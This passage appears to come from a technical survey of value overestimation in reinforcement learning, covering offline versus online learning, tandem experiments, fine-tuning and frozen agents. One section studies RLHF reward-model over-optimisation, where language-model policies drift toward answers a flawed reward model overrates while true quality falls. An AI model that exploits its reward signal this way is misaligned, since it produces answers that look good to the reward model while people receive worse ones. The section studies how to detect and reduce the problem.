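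The bound is exponential in the depth of the tree but not in the number of states, which itself doubles with every level. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states, but at γ = 0.99, γ⁻ᴴ is only 1.22. For 1,000 levels it is about 23,000. The paper's figure of roughly a billion also allows for a policy that takes every action at least 1% of the time. A depth of 1,000 is realistic because episodes of that length are common in simulated robotics, though such tasks are rarely structured as a tree with one rewarding leaf.

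The proof starts with all estimates at or near zero, and the rewarding action is worth 1, so the slow part is raising estimates that are too low. The theorem therefore supports the general point that bootstrapped learning can be very slow when informative states are rare, but it does not show that a large overestimate would last as long.

### Giving more weight to reliable targets

The remedy that gives *DisCor* its name (short for distribution correction) is to learn less from transitions whose targets are probably wrong. A second network estimates the accumulated error Δ of each value estimate:

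Δ(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − target| + γ Δ(s′, a′)

The first term is the error at this step, and the second is the error that comes in from the next one. Each transition then receives a weight proportional to

exp(−γ Δ(s′, a′) / τ)

where τ sets how strict the weighting is. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 5, a transition whose next estimate has no error gets a weight of 1, and one whose next estimate has an error of 10 gets 0.17. In the tree, the leaves start with full weight because no estimate enters their targets. As they become accurate, the weight of the states above them rises, and learning moves up the tree one level at a time. For the trees in the theorem, Kumar and colleagues put the number of rounds at a polynomial in H.

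By contrast, prioritised experience replay, an older and popular scheme, trains most on transitions where the estimate is furthest from the target, whether or not the target is accurate. It did poorly on the robot tasks in these experiments and in grid worlds with rare rewards.

Kumar and colleagues added their weighting to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and tested it on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. On most of six hard tasks, such as hammering a nail and inserting a peg, the weighted version reached a higher success rate or learned faster than plain SAC. When one policy learned ten tasks together, its success rate was 50% higher with the weighting. After 500,000 steps, the weighted version had made progress on seven of the ten tasks and plain SAC on three. With 50 tasks, plain SAC stalled for several million steps while the weighted version kept improving.

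The weighting also usually helped DQN in the three Atari games tested. In Breakout, DQN with weighting scored 175. A version of DQN whose targets include three observed rewards before the next estimate, and so depend less on bootstrapping, scored 37. In Pong, both scored 17.

On the usual simulated walking tasks, which SAC already learns well, the methods performed roughly equally. The weighted version did better than SAC with one walking body and worse with another. It did better than SAC again when random noise was added to the rewards. This pattern fits the paper's explanation, since noise and multiple tasks make it harder for correct information to travel back through the targets. It also suggests that ordinary online learning corrects its errors well enough on many tasks. Most of these comparisons rest on three or four runs per method, so small differences are weak evidence that one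 method is better.

As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, weighting only changes how much the agent learns from each transition it has. It cannot supply data the agent never collected, so an offline learner would still have no record of action B.

### Overestimates that persist during online training

The DQN and Double DQN agents that overestimated in almost every Atari game were learning online. Playing the game corrected individual estimates, but maximisation bias entered every new target, so training created more overestimates while it removed old ones.

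Online training can also produce far larger errors, like those seen in offline learning, when the agent makes many updates for each step it takes. Researchers raise the ratio of updates to steps to learn more from experience that is hard to collect. Offline learning is the extreme case, because the agent updates without taking any steps.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an artificial version of this problem. They let SAC collect 1,000 random transitions in a simple task, in which a simulated finger spins an object, then had it make 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those data before it could act again. The agent was in effect an offline learner during this pause. Its value estimates started at a sensible level and then rose sharply, even for the states and actions in the data.

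Once the agent could act again, it recovered in many cases, but slowly, because it first had to unlearn the inflated values. The longer the pause had been, the longer this took and the lower its scores were. Hussing and colleagues found that most such agents need only time and a great many new samples to recover, though some get stuck. An earlier study had concluded that they lose the ability to learn altogether. Even when agents do recover, the time and samples they need could cancel out the benefit of the extra updates.

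They trace the problem to actions outside the data, whose values the network overestimates. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, then amplifies the error because it carries momentum from one update to the next. To test this, they added a penalty that kept the policy close to the recorded actions, and the estimates grew much less. Such penalties are standard in offline learning, but in online learning a penalty that stays in place throughout training also stops the agent from exploring.

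SAC's estimates also diverged without any artificial pause. This happened at unpredictable moments throughout training in a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, with 32 updates per step. SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates to guard against overestimation, but this did not prevent the divergence.

A small change to the network did help. Before the critic's last layer, Hussing and colleagues rescale the vector of internal features to length 1, so that only the last layer can set the size of the estimates. With this change, the agent began to learn immediately after even the longest pause. On a benchmark of 15 tasks, the changed network did about as well with 8 updates per step as a standard network with periodic resets to random weights did with 32. The agent still collected the same kind of data in the same way, so the network and its optimiser evidently had a large part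 in the failure.

In one of Hussing and colleagues' tasks, a hopping robot, the modified agent got stuck when it used the lower of two critics' estimates but made progress with a single critic. They suspect that using two critics caused the opposite error, making the agent too pessimistic, like the agent that never tries C. But a single critic made learning unstable on some other tasks, so removing the second critic was not a general solution.

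In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found extrapolation error in online learning after giving the critic a richer input, a learned summary of the state and action in 256 numbers, to help it learn faster. On a simulated four-legged robot, the agent's performance rose overall but sometimes dropped suddenly, and these drops coincided with jumps in the value estimates. The stability of the estimates depended heavily on the size of the inputs that vary with the action. Making these inputs larger probably lets the network extrapolate more wildly for actions it has not seen.

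The solution from Fujimoto and colleagues relies on self-correction. They track the lowest and highest value estimates for the stored data and keep the next step's estimate in each training target within that range. This stabilises the estimate for an unseen action without making it accurate, which they consider enough "until the correction occurs", because the agent will try the action and observe the result. They note that offline learning lacks this feedback, so for that setting they also add a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

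### What remains true of the simple claim

The simple claim is that an online learner gets rid of its overestimates by acting on them. A short calculation shows how much of it survives bootstrapping. Let the gap e at a step be the agent's estimate minus its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate in the next state, so the estimate inside each target is the one it acts on next. If we add up the gaps over an episode, discounting later ones, all the estimates except the first cancel out:

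Q(s₀, a₀) − (r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + ...) = e₀ + γ e₁ + γ² e₂ + ...

The left side is the amount by which the agent overestimated its result. When the robot values the lane at 22, the gap at the high street is 0 and the gap at the lane is 22 − 17 = 5. The sum is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which equals the overestimate, 15.8 − 11.3. When results vary by chance, the relation holds on average.

If a greedy agent expects more than it gets, at least one gap on its route is positive. The agent passes through that point, so the transition enters its buffer. If training closes all the gaps on the route, the overestimate disappears, no matter how many of the targets were bootstrapped. This may take many trips, and in a network with shared weights, updates elsewhere may reopen a gap. But the agent keeps collecting the data needed to correct the estimate for as long as it keeps making the mistake.

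Even small gaps add up over a long episode. At γ = 0.99, an average gap of 0.01 per step produces an overestimate of about 1, which helps explain why mild overestimation is common in agents that play well. An underestimate may leave no gap. The agent that settled on A predicts 1 and receives 1, and nothing it observes along its route shows that it has underestimated C.

For an offline learner, the action with the highest estimate in the next state may be missing from the data. In the earlier example with states s0 and s1, the learner fits every recorded transition perfectly and values s0 at 9, but its policy then takes the unseen action in s1 and earns 0. The whole error comes from the estimate for that action, which is 10 too high and was never checked against data. Researchers can test how much this matters in practice by training a second learner on the experience of a first. A frozen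 agent does take the action and receive the 0 in every episode that leads there, but it makes no update that could correct the estimate.

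## What happens to learners denied their own experience

An offline learner may do worse than an online one because it cannot test its own estimates or because its dataset is poor. To distinguish these explanations, researchers train two learners on the same data and let only one choose the actions that produce it.

### Two learners, one dataset

In their 2019 paper on extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. Both used DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm. One agent controlled the robot for a million steps, and both trained on its replay buffer as it filled. The agent that did not control the robot performed much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the acting agent stayed stable.

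More varied data did not solve the problem. In another test, the acting agent added large random disturbances to its movements, and the offline learner then trained on the complete record of a million steps. Its estimates were still highly unstable and its performance suffered. When the data came from a fully trained expert, the learner soon favoured actions the expert did not take. Its estimates rose out of control and it failed to learn the task.

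Fujimoto and colleagues think a difference between the two agents' initial policies is enough to cause the failure. Suppose two parcel robots start with different random weights, so the first overrates a canal path and the second overrates an alley. Only the first robot drives, while the second watches. The first robot tries the canal path, and the disappointing result enters the buffer, where the second can learn from it too. But neither robot tries the alley, so the second continues to overrate it.

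### Active and passive agents in 57 games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expanded this comparison into a larger series of experiments. They based their approach on a 1963 study by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled the movements of two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision.

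In the "tandem" version for machines, an active and a passive agent both use Double DQN and start from different random weights. The active agent plays an Atari game for 200 million steps. Both agents train on the same batches of the active agent's experience in the same order. The passive agent plays only in test runs, which it does not learn from.

The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active ones. Ostrovski and colleagues found this across 57 Atari games, on small control tasks, and with a different type of agent. After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more.

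Such disagreement does not always lower the score. In Pong, for example, many moves have no lasting effect, and the passive agent did well. But in other games, a series of slightly worse moves can lead to states that the active agent rarely visits, where the passive agent's estimates are even less reliable.

In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. Passive agents also did badly in many other games, so huge overestimates cannot fully explain their poor performance. A small error is enough to make an agent play badly if it changes which action has the highest estimated value.

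### Separating the causes

Ostrovski and colleagues next tested how much of the failure came from bootstrapping. They trained the passive agent towards the active agent's targets instead of its own, so both networks received the same transitions and targets. This removed the passive network's overestimation relative to the active one, but most of the performance gap remained in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore made the overestimates larger, but it was not the main reason the passive agents played badly.

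Gaps in the data mattered more. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's, because the data included more of the actions that the active agent rated low. In one version, the game itself added randomness by sometimes ignoring the agent's choice and repeating its previous action, but this added no new kinds of action to the data and made little difference.

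In the most direct test, both agents played and filled separate buffers, and the passive agent trained on a mixture of the two. When its own data made up 10% to 20% of the mixture, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. A small share can help because a greedy agent's own data concentrate on the actions it overrates, as in the earlier example where two tries of action B were enough.

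Extra training on the active agent's data made the passive agent worse. But when Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent did not take, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games. The passive agent's network was therefore large enough to represent a good policy, and the agent had mainly lacked information about the actions missing from the data.

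How the network generalises also matters. In one variant, the agents shared the first four of their five layers, which only the active agent trained. The passive agent, which trained only the last layer, played as well as the active one. The more layers it trained separately, the worse it played. On the small control tasks, the gap between the two agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that wide networks have less need to treat different actions alike, and that deep ones may favour simpler solutions that generalise too far.

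### One copy stays frozen and the other keeps learning

In the tandem experiment, the agents started from different weights, so their policies differed from the beginning. Ostrovski and colleagues removed this difference in a "forked" version, where they trained a single agent normally, for example for 50 million steps, and then split it into two copies with identical weights.

One copy was frozen but kept playing and producing data with the same policy, including occasional random actions. The other copy kept training on this data but added none of its own. It therefore started with a good policy and received a continuous supply of new data from that policy.

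The copy that kept learning soon played much worse in all but the easiest games. The frozen copy's policy did not change, so the decline came from continued training on another agent's data, not from freezing the weights.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether Q-learning was responsible, since its targets bootstrap from other estimates and take a maximum over them. They replaced it with ordinary regression on observed returns, training the network to predict the discounted reward that had actually followed each recorded state and action. These targets involve neither bootstrapping nor a maximum. The predictions for the recorded actions became more accurate, but the policy still collapsed.

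Suppose that at the moment of the split, the network estimates the value of action A at 9.5 and action B at 8, while their true values are 10 and 8. The frozen copy almost always takes A, so B rarely appears in the data. Training corrects the estimate for A to 10, but because the two estimates share weights, the estimate for B might drift up to 10.5. The average error on the data has fallen, but a greedy agent now takes B and gets 8 instead of 10.

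Overestimates can worsen the performance of an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, even if its training method never uses a maximum.

The collapse was slower when the learning copy trained on a fixed replay buffer from before the split. The buffer held only a million transitions, but they came from many successive versions of the policy and so covered more alternatives. The learning copy also kept more of its skill when the frozen copy acted more randomly after the split.

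Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture from these results that deep reinforcement learning is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution", unless strong constraints or other built-in assumptions stabilise it. Their experiments support this for the algorithms they tested, but other offline learners have done much better on larger datasets.

### Good results from large and varied datasets

The best-known counterexample also comes from Atari. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained five DQN agents on each of 60 games and saved everything each agent experienced, about 50 million transitions from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy. They then trained new agents offline on each record.

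The table gives the offline agents' median scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained online DQN is 100%.

| Offline algorithm | Median score | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. REM (random ensemble mixture) keeps many value estimates and trains random weighted averages of them. Neither method constrains the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, so offline learning can evidently succeed without that constraint.

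The top row is the closest match to the tandem experiment because the online and offline agents used the same algorithm, and the offline agent still did worse in most games. In the other rows, the offline agent also had a better optimiser or algorithm than the online DQN. Agarwal and colleagues also report the best scores from regular test runs in the game. Without such tests, an offline learner could not reliably be stopped at its best point.

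Ostrovski and colleagues think the size of the dataset explains much of the difference between Agarwal and colleagues' results and their own. Their passive agent also saw the active agent's whole history, but at any time it trained only on a buffer of the latest million transitions. Once the active agent stopped making a mistake, the evidence against it soon dropped out of the buffer. Agarwal and colleagues' learners kept all 50 million transitions, so they could train on the early failures throughout.

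Ostrovski and colleagues found that giving the passive agent a larger buffer helped, but in the range they tried, it mostly delayed the decline. When they used QR-DQN as the passive learner, it did significantly better than Double DQN in some games and worse in others, so a better algorithm alone does not reliably replace the missing experience.

### How much interaction is enough

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to agents that learn a model of their environment. It uses DreamerV3, which trains a "world model" to predict what follows each action, then trains its policy on episodes imagined with that model. If the world model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy learns to go there. An online agent then goes there in the actual environment, and the new data correct the model where its error affected the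 policy.

Chen and colleagues compared three agents on 31 tasks, including walking, moving objects with a robot arm and playing simple games. The active agent learned online, the tandem agent trained on the same batches as the active agent in the same order, and the passive agent had the active agent's complete dataset from the start. Both offline agents tended to perform worse than the active one, although the passive agent sometimes learned faster at first.

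In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median state on its final route had appeared 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. The offline agents strayed into places where the world model predicted badly, and the bad predictions led to more bad moves. Even when they returned to a familiar area, their policies soon led them out again.

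Chen and colleagues also gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. This nearly closed the gap for a simulated hopping robot but left a large one for a four-legged robot. A better world model is therefore not always enough, because the policy trained within it can still reach states the active agent did not visit.

Expert data made the problem worse. A passive agent trained only on the later half of the active agent's experience did worse than one trained on the full record, which also contained early mistakes and detours. By contrast, passive agents did well on data from an agent that explored places where the predictions of several models differed. On hard tasks, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data, and a mixture of task and exploration rewards could work better.

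As in the Atari experiments, a little self-generated data helped the passive agent a lot. It generally matched the active agent's performance when 10% of its data was self-generated. An adaptive version collected new data only when the world model's error was at least about a third higher on the agent's own test episodes than on the stored data. It reached similar scores with an average of 5.67% self-generated data across the 31 tasks. The share was 9.8% in a pick-and-place task but only 0.5% in Space Invaders, where the passive agent could already do well without any.

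The agent's actual amount of interaction is higher than 5.67%, because it also had to play four test episodes at every check to measure its error. Still, the result suggests that an agent needs its own experience mainly in the states where its policy differs from the existing data.

### When an offline learner goes online

Developers often train an agent offline and then fine-tune it by letting it continue learning online. The agent may not improve steadily during fine-tuning, even though online experience can correct its remaining overestimates. Many offline algorithms prevent overestimates by lowering the estimated values of actions outside the dataset, and estimates that are too low can make the agent perform worse once it goes online.

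*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers discard the old dataset at this point. In a simulated kitchen task, agents trained with two popular offline algorithms, CQL and IQL, fell to almost 0% success at the start of fine-tuning and did not recover. Cal-QL, a version of CQL meant to keep values at a realistic scale, recovered from the initial drop but improved little beyond its offline performance.

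Zhou and colleagues call the process behind this a "downward spiral". Suppose the agent correctly values an action at 10. Online, the action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where offline training has lowered every action's estimate to −5. With no immediate reward and γ at 0.9, the new target for the action is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't help, because all the estimates in the next state are low. Training therefore lowers the correct estimate towards −4.5, and the targets for earlier states then use the lower value.

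If the agent also keeps using a pessimistic algorithm online, that algorithm continues to lower the values of actions the agent has not tried. Meanwhile, the policy adapts to the distorted values and loses what it learned offline. By the time the values recover, the policy may be too poor to collect useful data. The gaps between estimates and targets stay small on the new data throughout but grow much larger on the old data, so a developer who checked only the new data would miss the problem.

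Their solution is a short warm-up of 5,000 steps, during which the agent acts with its offline policy unchanged and collects data. It then trains on those data and continues with an ordinary online algorithm, without pessimism. Performance may still dip at first, but it recovers quickly. On seven simulated tasks, this method clearly outperformed the other methods that discarded the old data.

Warming up with the agent's own data also worked better than starting with 5,000 transitions from the offline dataset. The new transitions come from the states the agent's policy reaches, so they help correct the value estimates there before the policy changes.

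Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of online operation, including an 11-minute warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. Another method, which had the offline data in its buffer but started without a trained policy, had no successes after 50 minutes.

Later studies confirm that moving from offline to online learning is difficult. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also traces failures to diverging values and rapidly growing errors on the old data. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with IQL lowered the average performance of offline policies in almost all its tests. But in a longer run with a hopping robot, performance fell sharply, recovered, and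 by a million steps was better than before fine-tuning. A temporary drop can therefore look permanent in a short test.

It is less clear whether the value estimates from offline training are worth keeping. Zhou and colleagues found them helpful in maze tasks, where the data covered many routes, but not in some other tasks. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found no advantage in fine-tuning from pretrained values. Its explanation is that the offline data support estimates for the policy that produced them, while fine-tuning needs estimates for a new, better policy. More offline training to maximise value did not close the gap.

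*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the offline policy but starts with a new critic, which avoids the errors a critic may acquire through long training on the offline data. The new critic first trains briefly on those data so that its random initial estimates do not immediately ruin the policy.

The policy can also deteriorate if it keeps learning by imitation. Some agents use a model of the recorded behaviour to propose actions. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that after developers remove the old data, continued imitation makes this model copy the agent's own limited recent experience. Its actions become less varied, so the critic gets less useful data. Freezing the behaviour model but continuing value learning substantially improved three algorithms across seven groups of tasks. Keeping part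 of the agent fixed while its value estimates adjusted to new experience also helped in Zhou and colleagues' warm-up.

### Language models and their reward models

A language model can also learn from rewards that overrate some of its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade the language model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. Training then makes the language model, called the policy, more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

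The reward model can be wrong about answers unlike those people have judged. If it scores some of them too highly, training will steer the language model towards them. After a while, the predicted reward may keep rising while people would rate the answers as worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It resembles the error of an actor that follows a faulty critic, but it does not require bootstrapping, because the reward model can score the whole answer at once.

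An early comparison shows that a learner can produce its own data without getting it corrected. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. They trained an offline policy directly on its judgements of a fixed set of answers. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same judgements, then kept that model fixed while it judged the policy's new answers.

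Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies that had moved equally far from the original language model in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On all four datasets, the online policy generally did better and reached a higher peak. The difference was clearer on the summarization and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

They then saved all the answers and judgements from the online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. This brought little improvement on three of the four datasets, even though the offline policy now had the same data. The online policy had apparently benefited from receiving judgements on the kinds of answers it was currently producing. But with a simpler training method, which only imitated the better of two answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so the benefit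 of the original order depends on the training method.

Online training did not prevent over-optimisation. As the policy changed, its answers became less like those the preference model had trained on, so the model became less accurate, and eventually the policy got worse. The policy was like a parcel robot that tries the canal path but records its predicted travel time instead of the actual time. To correct the preference model, someone has to judge the policy's current answers.

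Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, again with a larger model in place of people. In each round, they collected judgements of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy again. With the first round's reward model, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the original model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that divergence.

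The best results came from training the reward model on all the judgements so far and restarting the policy from the original language model in each round. The extra data were part of the reason, but a reward model trained only on the latest judgements, without extra data, also avoided the collapse. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

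Correcting the reward model did not always repair a policy that had already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The policy's answers had become less varied, which left less room for further training to improve them.

More recently, Ye and Benton (2026) measured the benefit of refreshed feedback for stronger models. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, they trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment, with stronger Claude models as expert judges. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. They then measured how much of this gain a cheaper reward model could recover.

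| Reward model | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with no expert examples | 8% | 39% |
| Refreshed through new instructions or examples in its prompt | up to 35% | up to about 35% |
| Refreshed through further training on expert feedback | about 80% to 100% | about 100% |

The figures for the fixed reward model are its best results before over-optimisation, which began within a few hundred training steps. Ye and Benton had to check the policy regularly with the expert to find that point. For the stories, further training on expert feedback recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training needed, and the full gain with three times fewer. For the plans, it recovered the full gain with ten times fewer.

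Refreshing the reward model accounts for only part of the difference between the top and bottom rows. The versions in the bottom row also trained on thousands of expert judgements before the policy began to learn, while the fixed model did not. A fairer test of refreshing alone would give both models the same initial training. The results also come from only one or two runs per method.

A reward model may remain easy to exploit even with new judgements. For the stories, Ye and Benton trained one version on the expert's numerical scores without the written explanations. Each refresh brought this version back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps. A version that learned from the full explanations was much more robust. If a reward model generalises poorly, the policy can find new errors faster than occasional feedback removes them.

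Updating the reward model continuously may reduce this delay. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the reward model and the language model as new judgements arrived. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, their method matched offline RLHF using 200,000. It also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used this to choose informative comparisons, so online updating was only one source of the improvement.

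*AERO* (2026) reduces the number of outside judgements needed by using them only when a group of reward models disagree. When the reward models agree, their shared preference becomes the label. The language model learns from both kinds of label, but the reward models learn only from the outside judgements. Training them on their own labels too would mean using their predictions as evidence, and they would gradually become less accurate.

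## The argument from offline learners to frozen agents

The argument that a frozen agent keeps the uncorrected errors of an offline learner has five premises:

1. An agent corrects an overestimate only by acting on it and updating from the result.
2. A frozen agent does not update.
3. It meets states in which nothing has ever checked its value estimates.
4. Some of those estimates are too high.
5. The agent prefers the options that those high estimates favour.

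If all five are true, a frozen agent keeps acting on overestimates that it will never correct.

Suppose the parcel robot has finished training and now works with fixed weights in an unfamiliar town. At one junction it values an alley at 14 and the main road at 11.3. The value for the main road is correct, but the alley is worth only 5. The robot takes the alley every morning and loses 6.3 points each time, or 630 points over 100 mornings. An online learner would make this mistake only once, as with the canal path.

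The robot can make these mistakes even if its training has no fault and its network doesn't tend to guess high. If its estimates were too low as often as too high, it would still pick the streets it overrated and ignore those it underrated. In this strong form of the argument, a frozen agent errs as an offline learner does, by choosing options because it overrates them. A weak form claims only that a frozen agent makes mistakes in unfamiliar states, for whatever reason, and keeps making them. The two forms call for different remedies. Lowering uncertain value estimates would keep the robot out of the alley, but it would not help a robot that steers badly on cobblestones.

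### Is acting the only correction?

Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) support the first premise in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, writing that without new evidence an offline agent "can become increasingly deluded".

But a learner can lower an overestimate without taking the action itself. It can learn from records of someone else taking the action, which is probably one reason Agarwal and colleagues' offline learners did well on 50 million varied transitions. A network can also generalise, so that a few slow trips down one alley lower its estimates for other alleys. Many offline methods subtract a penalty from estimates that have little support in the data.

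All of these work only while the agent is still training. The penalty also lowers estimates without evidence, including some that were right or already too low. The premise is therefore more accurate if it requires evidence about the option or a similar one. When nobody else has supplied that evidence, a learner has to act to get it. A frozen robot in a new town can't use evidence from either source.

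Another difficulty is that acting and updating do not always correct an error when targets are bootstrapped, as Kumar and colleagues found. A frozen agent lacks even this unreliable correction, but freezing is a disadvantage only where online learning would have corrected the error.

### Errors that spread and errors that stay

The second premise holds by definition, although memory of the current episode can still change a frozen agent's behaviour. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that classical offline learning also treats the finished policy as a fixed decision rule and leaves later correction out of its objective. So both kinds of agent lack this correction, but the consequences differ.

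An offline learner keeps computing new targets, so its errors can spread for as long as training continues. *SMAC* (2026) describes how these errors can reinforce the policy's choice of bad actions. A frozen agent computes no targets, so its errors do not grow, shrink or spread.

In the earlier example with states s0 and s1, the unseen action in s1 is worth 0, but the network estimates it at 10, and γ is 0.9. Now add a state before s0 in which the agent can either go to s0 for no immediate reward or take an exit worth 2. If the network still has its correct estimate of 0.9 for s0, going there appears to be worth 0.81, so the agent takes the exit. Once training has raised the estimate for s0 to 9, going there appears to be worth 8.1, so the agent gives up the exit's reward of 2 and ends with 0.

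An agent frozen before the error spread would make the mistake in s1 only if it happened to get there, while an agent frozen afterwards would head for s1 from further away. Freezing preserves any errors already learned in training, so an offline learner still has its inflated values when it is deployed.

States that the agent first meets after deployment are another case. Training targets use the next states recorded in the data, so a state outside the data never supplies a target, and errors in its estimates do not spread to other states by bootstrapping. The large overestimates known from offline learning mostly begin with unfamiliar *actions* in familiar states. The strong argument extends them to unfamiliar *states*, where bootstrapping could not amplify them. Training may have raised or lowered the estimates for these states through shared weights, but the estimates have not changed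 since the weights were frozen.

A frozen agent's losses grow instead because it repeats the same error. The robot loses 6.3 points each time it reaches the junction, and 1,000 copies of it would lose 6,300 points every morning. Even so, leaving an error in place can be better than continuing to train on poor data. In the forked tandem experiment, the frozen copy kept its skill while the copy that went on learning lost it.

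Gulcehre and colleagues' method separates the spread of errors from the choice of actions. They train the value network with the target

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the data show the behaviour policy taking next. Since the target contains no maximum and no unseen action, overestimates of unseen actions cannot enter it. The agent first picks the action with the highest estimate at deployment. Gulcehre and colleagues describe this as a single step of policy improvement, compared with the many steps that ordinary Q-learning takes during training.

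That one step still relies on extrapolation, because the agent compares estimates for actions that the data may not cover. They therefore add a penalty during training whenever another action's estimate comes too close to that of the recorded action or exceeds it:

max(Q(s, other) − Q(s, recorded) + ν, 0)²

Here ν is the margin by which the recorded action's value should exceed the value of any other action. With a margin of 1, if the recorded action is valued at 11 and another at 14, the penalty is (14 − 11 + 1)² = 16. The penalty is weighted more heavily in episodes that went well. The complete method reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude and outperformed other offline methods on a standard set of Atari data.

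This is good evidence that much of an offline learner's trouble comes from repeated maximisation during training, which an agent avoids once its weights are fixed. It also supports the fifth premise, since Gulcehre and colleagues needed a further safeguard for the choice at deployment. A single greedy step can also do harm, because the policy in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments collapsed even after plain regression on observed returns.

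### Which estimates training has checked

An agent that learned online has already tried many of the options it once overrated, so the errors that remain when its developers freeze it differ from those of an agent that learned offline.

| Estimate | After online training | After offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state, action well covered by the data | Mostly accurate | Accurate unless errors have spread to it |
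| Familiar state, untried action | Often too low; seldom the agent's favourite | May be too high and the agent's favourite |
| Unfamiliar state | Unchecked | Unchecked |

The middle row is the main objection to treating all frozen agents as offline learners. A robot that learned by driving and stays in the same town is unlikely to choose an overrated street, because it has already tried the streets it rates highly. Its remaining errors are typically underestimates, like that of action C earlier, which make it miss good options. The robot that learned from logs can still overrate the canal path on its first day of service.

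Online interaction does not correct every overestimated value. An online learner's estimates for actions it no longer takes can drift as training changes the shared weights, and developers may stop training just before the learner would have tested one of those estimates. Online interaction also doesn't protect the agent in states unlike those it has experienced, so the third premise applies to both robots there.

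How often an agent reaches such states depends partly on whether the world changes. Ni and colleagues note that the dynamics, the rewards or the task may change after data collection. But a fixed policy's own small errors can also lead it into unfamiliar states when nothing in the world has changed.

### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains how errors compound in robots that learn from demonstrations. A small error moves the robot into a state the expert would rarely have visited. The policy has little relevant training there, so it makes more errors, which move the robot even further from the states the expert would have visited.

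Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly the cost can grow. Their result concerns a policy that imitates an expert over T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of following policy π, and ε is the probability that the policy acts differently from the expert, averaged over the states that *the expert* visits. Then

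J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Over T steps, the probability that the policy leaves the expert's path is at most about Tε. After that, it may be in unfamiliar states and incur the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying this total by the probability of leaving gives T²ε.

With 100 steps and one error in a thousand, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be 0.1. If the first mistake spoiled every later step, the expected cost would be about 4.9, and doubling the task to 200 steps would raise it to 18.8, almost four times as much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks show this quadratic growth, so no better bound holds in general. The bound describes the worst case, and a policy that recovers after a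 mistake does much better.

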